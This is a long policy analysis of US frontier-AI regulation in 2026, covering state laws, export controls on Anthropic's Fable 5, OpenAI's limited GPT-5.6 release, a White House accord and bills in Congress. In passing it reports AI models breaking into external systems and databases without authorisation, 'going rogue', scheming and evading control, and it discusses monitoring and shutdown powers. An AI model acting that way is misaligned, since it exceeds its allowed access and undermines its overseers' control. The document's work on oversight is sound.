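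It is too early to say much by that standard. The Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, so the public does not yet have an official count of what developers have reported. Ziosi and colleagues concentrate on decisions California still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. These are large gaps. For example, an official would learn almost nothing from a framework that says "we test for dangerous capabilities and respond appropriately", and a company could hardly break it.

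They also say California should do more to strengthen the supply and quality of outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They note that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorisation. One member of the group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. These ties make the report well informed about implementation, but readers may want the view of someone less involved on whether disclosure is enough.

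*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, views them favourably. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and credits the laws with holding developers to their own commitments. The libertarian Reason Foundation also praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of pre-deployment approval, which leaves room to write rules about demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks.

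This argument is strongest where mistakes are reversible. If a released model helps fraudsters, the developer can change it and the legislature can respond. The argument is weaker for a risk of thousands of deaths, where the first demonstration of the risk would be the disaster the law was meant to prevent, or for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

Other critics want the law to do more. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough". Illinois's audits will address much of this complaint, but they don't begin until 2028.

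Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It appeared ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses the text rather than how companies have behaved. Moses, writing in November, argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, including cases of models going rogue. If that is right, the "trust" half of the Californian approach is weak, and outside evaluators should get priority over longer reports.

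OpenAI would prefer federal rules to state ones, and has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. Requirements based on capability would cover a model like Heron, which none of the state laws described here cover.

California's legislators have already proposed several further measures. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that lawmakers want independent auditors to work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes two bills from 7 December. AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry law, would strengthen SB 53 and has the Assembly's speaker as a co-author. SB 27, by Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing that a developer may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and impose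 a delay before a company can use a new model for AI research. That delay would apply inside the company, whether or not it ever released the model. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. All of these proposals are at the very start of the legislative process.

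## The United States in June 2026: export controls used to limit a release

No US state can stop the launch of an AI model. In June 2026 the federal government limited two launches, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. It issued an export-control order to Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models and said he was not creating a licensing requirement.

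### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the benchmark to determine which models count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The threshold is based on capability, so Heron could be covered even though its training compute is too low for the state laws. But the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which makes it hard for a company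 to work out in advance whether its model will be covered.

A developer that takes part can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The order allows government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe this as 30 days before public release. If Alder planned to release Heron to security firms on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, officials could start testing on 2 May, about two months before the public launch. The order gives them no power to delay either date, whatever they find.

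It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but a draft from May already contained the same exclusion. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because of worries that the text would get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported.

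The exclusion limits only what agencies may do under that section of the order. Agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

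On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any "foreign person" could access either model. The term covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including people working in the country and Anthropic's own employees. The government had learned of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

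9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was the version with more safeguards. Officials can vet a hundred organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable.

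The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it down. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safeguard trained while the company was working with the government. It also promises designated agencies expanded early access to Anthropic's most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says these commitments persuaded the department to lift the controls. Anthropic describes them as partly a continuation of existing work. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government on which further partners should get Mythos 5.

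### The limited release of GPT-5.6

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked but did not order OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each participant, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. The company added that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration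 agreed to a broad release, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that it came the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, as the company said. But Commerce was still keeping Fable 5 off the market when OpenAI opened the preview, so a company planning a launch that week would have had good reason to think refusing was risky.

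### How a letter became a release limit

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. It also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The Commerce Department normally publishes a rule on which items need a licence. It can also use an "is-informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence. As Lawfare explains, this avoids the delay of public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to bar all foreigners worldwide from a commercial AI service.

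Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an awkward basis for a worldwide rule, because it put ordinary Canadians under the same requirement as Russian intelligence officers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

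A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never the weights. Commerce's own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

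Commerce's best answer is probably that access to a model can leak some of what its weights contain through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this is unpersuasive because the deemed-export rules leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The directive also went much further than distillation would justify, since it blocked even a person who wanted to ask one question. Lawfare, by contrast, calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

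Anthropic was told little about the reasons for the order and had few ways to challenge it. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials described their evidence only orally. When Bloomberg (2026) asked about the letter, a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment. Anthropic could seek a licence or ask the department to reconsider, but both meant persuading the body that had issued the order. Otherwise, it would have to sue. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access to a model counts as an export.

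Unlike these export controls, a release rule in a statute would specify in advance which models it covers and what a developer has to show, and it would apply to every developer. The EU's AI Act is vague about how much risk is too much, but even it sets conditions for withdrawing a model and lets the company be heard before it is fined.

The export directive restricted who could use the model, whereas a statute could also address whether the model is safe. The shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could lawfully have kept serving every American, including criminals. The R Street Institute points out that nothing in the directive stopped a US user from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

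The letter's great advantage was speed. It took a model offline in one evening, whereas the EU's procedure has no fast track for emergencies. If a model were about to help attackers shut down hospitals, a few hours would matter greatly.

### The dispute over the directive

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler testified that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said that this kind of letter did not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications, and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow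 the path in the June order.

There is a reasonable argument for acting. Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record. Commerce had no AI statute to use, and waiting for Congress to write one was not a serious option if officials believed that the safeguards had failed.

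The argument for this particular decision is harder to assess, because the government has not published its evaluation. Kessler said that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for the assessment. But Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since very strong safeguards may still not be strong enough for such a capable model, but the government has not said how strong is enough. Lutnick's explanation, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), was that officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, but engineers could not test a model against that criterion.

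Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the weakness was narrow, that less capable models already on the market could do the same things, and that no developer can make safeguards perfect. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this view, but Commerce did accept the model's return within three weeks, after one additional safeguard. That is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the problem was small, and also with the view that pressure worked, because the government obtained a fix and promises of earlier access.

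Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Critics outside the company mostly objected to the method too. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to one president deciding in secret which models may launch and who gets them early. A president could, for example, name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. The paper calls for Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Some current bills attempt this.

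In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Just Security notes that some observers wondered whether the government was singling the company out. No public evidence shows that this earlier dispute led to the June directive. But because the directive came in a private letter without detailed reasons, Anthropic and outside observers have little chance of ruling out a connection.

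"De facto licensing" fairly describes late June and early July, when OpenAI waited for the administration's agreement before a broad launch. Whether the term still fits depends on how officials have used the voluntary framework since then, and there is little public information about that.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Officials met developers the next day, and according to Fortune (2026) the companies present agreed to the framework. The administration decided not to publish the text, although the June order classifies only the benchmarking process. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official told reporters that the document was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

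The known details come from people briefed on the White House meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, possibly because staged access suits a developer that controls access, so it does not address dangerous models whose weights anyone can download.

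The secrecy is worst for developers that were not part of the discussions. Under the June order, Alder can ask the government whether Heron is covered, but it cannot first read the framework to see what it would be agreeing to. The order sets no penalty for declining to take part, though after Kessler's testimony Alder's lawyers would probably advise against it.

### The White House accord of 29 September

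In September the administration turned to the companies' internal controls. After a White House meeting on the 29th, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), and staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the controls were working, and to have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

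The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. According to the accord, it may later "make sense to codify these steps". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the reporters it was unwise to put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents involving AI models.

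The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

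The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditor may have little to review except the roadmap and the company's existing practices. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit, and the published deadlines do not make a model's release depend on one. A signatory could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the first audit report in the summer.

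The promise brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois's mandatory audits start in 2028. The audits could be quite useful if they test whether the controls work, for instance by trying to get a model past its monitoring, instead of checking that the company has a written procedure. The accord's wording allows either, and each company will choose and hire its own auditor.

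## Bills before the US Congress: licensed verifiers, early access and emergency orders

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because it had no AI statute to use. Several bills in Congress would create one, but none is law. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Government-licensed private bodies would assess the largest developers under the bill, and the secretary of commerce could suspend a model in an emergency. Other bills would set conditions for releasing a model, and one would ban the most capable systems.

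Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to a press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act.

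### Three tiers, and thresholds that can only rise

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company enters the lowest tier as soon as it starts such a training run. The two higher tiers depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

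| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report on the risks of internal use |
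| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The first two tiers resemble the laws of California and Illinois, but federal officials would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, so a developer couldn't comply with a vague one. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

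A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending condition. A laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years and earned $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a framework or be audited. It might have one of the most capable models in the world but not have started selling it.

The bill bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement differs from a licence because the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it.

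A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithms. These instructions conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, as the European Commission can do with its own. The ban on lowering thresholds does protect small companies from officials who keep expanding their own powers. But Heron would be outside the Act, as it is outside the state laws, and the Under Secretary could not bring it in by regulation.

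### How a verifier gets and loses its licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe.

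Nobody can honestly promise that with today's tests, so an official who applied the standard literally would license no one. The very large developers' main duty, to hire an IVO, would then never begin, because it starts a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. Even if all goes well, the duty would start late. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such licence followed on 1 January 2028, these developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire an IVO.

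The 180 days may also be too short. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post through a definition, authorises no budget or special hiring, and allows very few fees. The critique argues that a new office will take longer to get going than the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation would.

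An IVO must lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence or if technology makes its methods obsolete. It also loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it shows that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception would give a verifier good reason to put every doubt in writing. The verifier might also recommend far more corrections than are useful, since a long list protects its licence and the developer pays for the work.

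An IVO risks little beyond losing its licence. If a catastrophe occurs, the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over models it assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A power company that lost $2 billion in an attack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. The bill forbids an IVO to lie in its reports but sets no fine for doing so.

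A good argument for some immunity is that a small organisation of testers could not survive a claim for billions of dollars, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without protection, perhaps nobody would apply. The bill could have addressed this by capping damages, or by protecting only verifiers that took reasonable care. The immunity does not cover the developer, which victims could still sue under ordinary law.

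### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion if the IVO values a life at $10 million. If the model's anticipated benefits are $20 billion a year, it passes easily. It still passes if the chance is 1 in 100, which raises the expected loss to $10 billion. At 1 in 50, the expected loss equals the benefits. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite results on the same model.

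The test also does not require cheap precautions. If a $5 million safeguard would halve the risk of that attack, the model passes without it, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, which is a better standard here because it takes into account what more the developer could have done. Under the federal test, a more useful model can also be more dangerous and still pass.

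Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and a standard of zero risk would stop every frontier model. However, the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. A patient who takes a drug mostly gets both the benefit and the risk, whereas a disease engineered with a model's help might kill people who never used the model.

### What happens after a report

An IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Suppose a developer receives a report on 1 June that recommends corrections:

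1. By 15 June, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about them.
2. Within seven days of that answer, so by 22 June at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By 1 July, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

If an IVO concludes between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond instead of fourteen. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident.

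The IVO continuously assesses the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, but it does not approve each model before release. If the developer with the June report finishes a new model in August, it can publish its transparency report and launch on 1 September without waiting for the IVO's opinion. A diligent IVO would have looked at the model before the launch, because it has a right of access to the developer's systems and records and its remit includes internal use. However, its next regular report is not due until December.

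The bill also leaves unclear what happens if the IVO's opinion is unfavorable. It sets fines for developers that fail to answer the report or misstate what they are doing, but does not expressly fine those that answer honestly and leave the problem unfixed. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might make some corrections compulsory, but the phrase could equally refer to the verifier's own failings. Publicity and the prospect of lawsuits after a disaster would put some pressure on the developer. An IVO's finding leads directly towards a release limit only if the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

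### The emergency order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

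The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the disaster itself need not be close. A model that could plausibly help somebody build a weapon someday already presents such a risk. A secretary could therefore read section 8 as covering most models with serious dangerous capabilities, though a court might insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

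The procedure has two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days, so an order served on 1 March could last until 15 April. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the department must hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary, who may appoint the hearing officer, must decide within 30 days of the request.

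To keep the model suspended after the provisional order lapses, the secretary must first issue a final order that gives the facts and reasons in writing. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on 10 April, which leaves five days to issue the final order. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point, and must lift it once the danger has passed.

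A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. No court can review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, even though a short suspension can do most of the commercial damage. The June controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed them under section 8 and lifted them before any judge considered whether they were justified.

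The process would still have been much better than the one Anthropic got. The order would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. Congress would have received a copy within three days, and the secretary could not have issued another order on the same facts after a provisional order lapsed.

The bill also makes section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, can limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other measure taken on that ground. This is clearly aimed at improvised restrictions like the June letter, but a future commerce secretary could avoid it fairly easily. Commerce justified the letter partly by the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and the secretary could use export law again by citing that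 danger without mentioning catastrophe.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It could apply to a developer of any size with a model above 10^26 FLOP, but not to Heron. If Alder were about to sell a tool that could shut down hospitals, the government would have to rely on export controls and phone calls again.

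*The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, a favourable analysis by Policy Gradients, calls the emergency power unique to this bill, but a similar proposal appeared on the same day. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to take emergency action. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would probably disable the department's power, because the clause overrides any other law that does not expressly refer to section 8.

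### Bills that act on the release itself

The oldest of the current proposals, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make deployment conditional on government testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to start evaluating these systems for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior".

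Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, $1 million is the maximum.

The bill's condition for release is cooperation, so a developer that handed over everything would meet it even if its model then did alarmingly well at designing weapons. The bill leaves the next step to Congress. According to Congress.wiki's copy of the text, the bill requires a plan for permanent oversight that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It is sensible to test before writing the licence conditions, because so little is known about which results should stop a launch. A department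 with an open-ended right to request material could also delay a release by continuing to ask for more.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has concentrated on early access. His July 2026 bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could treat as a cost of doing business. A later Warner bill, which opponents blocked on 29 September 2026, set the period at 45 days. To launch Heron on 1 July, Alder would have had to deliver the weights by 10 June under the first bill and by 17 May under the second.

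The July bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover Heron. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). This definition accounts for users who remove a model's safeguards, but it is hard to apply because a developer has to guess what other people could modify its model to do.

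The 21-day period is shorter than the 30 days allowed under the June executive order, but that order is voluntary and does not require anyone to hand over weights. Having the weights would let the NSA test a model more thoroughly, but would also create another place from which a spy could steal them. If the NSA found a severe danger during the 21 days, it would need a power from some other law to stop the launch.

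Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on Senate talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. This proposal comes closest of these to a lasting release limit based on the safety of a particular model. It is also the hardest to assess, because the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

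The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would restrict AI well before release. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. Without the list, the ban would apply only after somebody had built superintelligent AI. But because precursors appear before superintelligence, the list may well cover systems already in use. Reason magazine made this objection in November, arguing that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

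### The dispute over pre-emption

Supporters of federal regulation have been more divided over which state laws to override than over any safety rule. The June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A copy of the article on ArcaMax adds that these included a California law on disclosing training data. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

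Trahan and Obernolte then revised it. The July bill pre-empts state law on only three subjects, all connected with catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Trahan's office says the change answered the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now backs the bill. The change is also close to what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants, which is for Congress to displace state law only for the specific function it takes over.

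The revision had drawbacks. The June draft's pre-emption would have expired after three years, but the July text has no expiry date. The sponsors also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, another online critique, calls the best part of the draft. It notes that an employee could still report a danger to the Under Secretary but would have no protection against being fired for it.

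The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets, but the clause itself is less clear, because a state could argue that duties already in force are not new.

Pre-emption would apply from the day of enactment, but developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a company could stop following California's rules on frameworks that day and would not have to publish a federal one until March 2028. It would still have to publish federal transparency reports on new models in the meantime.

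The clause on incidents covers reports about any "AI model", while the federal duty to report applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP. If thieves took Heron's weights, Alder would not have to tell the federal government, and no state could require a report under a law aimed at AI developers. The clauses on disclosure and audits may have the same effect, but a court might limit them to frontier models, because they refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only for those models.

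The states might keep their strongest option, a plain prohibition on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, like the one in SB 1047. The text displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports more clearly than it displaces such a prohibition, even though those rules are milder. Developers would certainly argue that the prohibition conflicts with the federal scheme, and they might win.

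Companies want a single standard to avoid overlapping audits, which is reasonable if the federal rules are at least as strong as the ones they replace and take effect at the same time. On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could still set stricter rules. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power over dangerous models. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the bill's text.

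### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted a section on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The July text requires a loss of control to be reported within 72 hours but sets no standard for the test environments meant to prevent one.

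The Senate talks stopped before the November election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). No agreed text appears to have followed.

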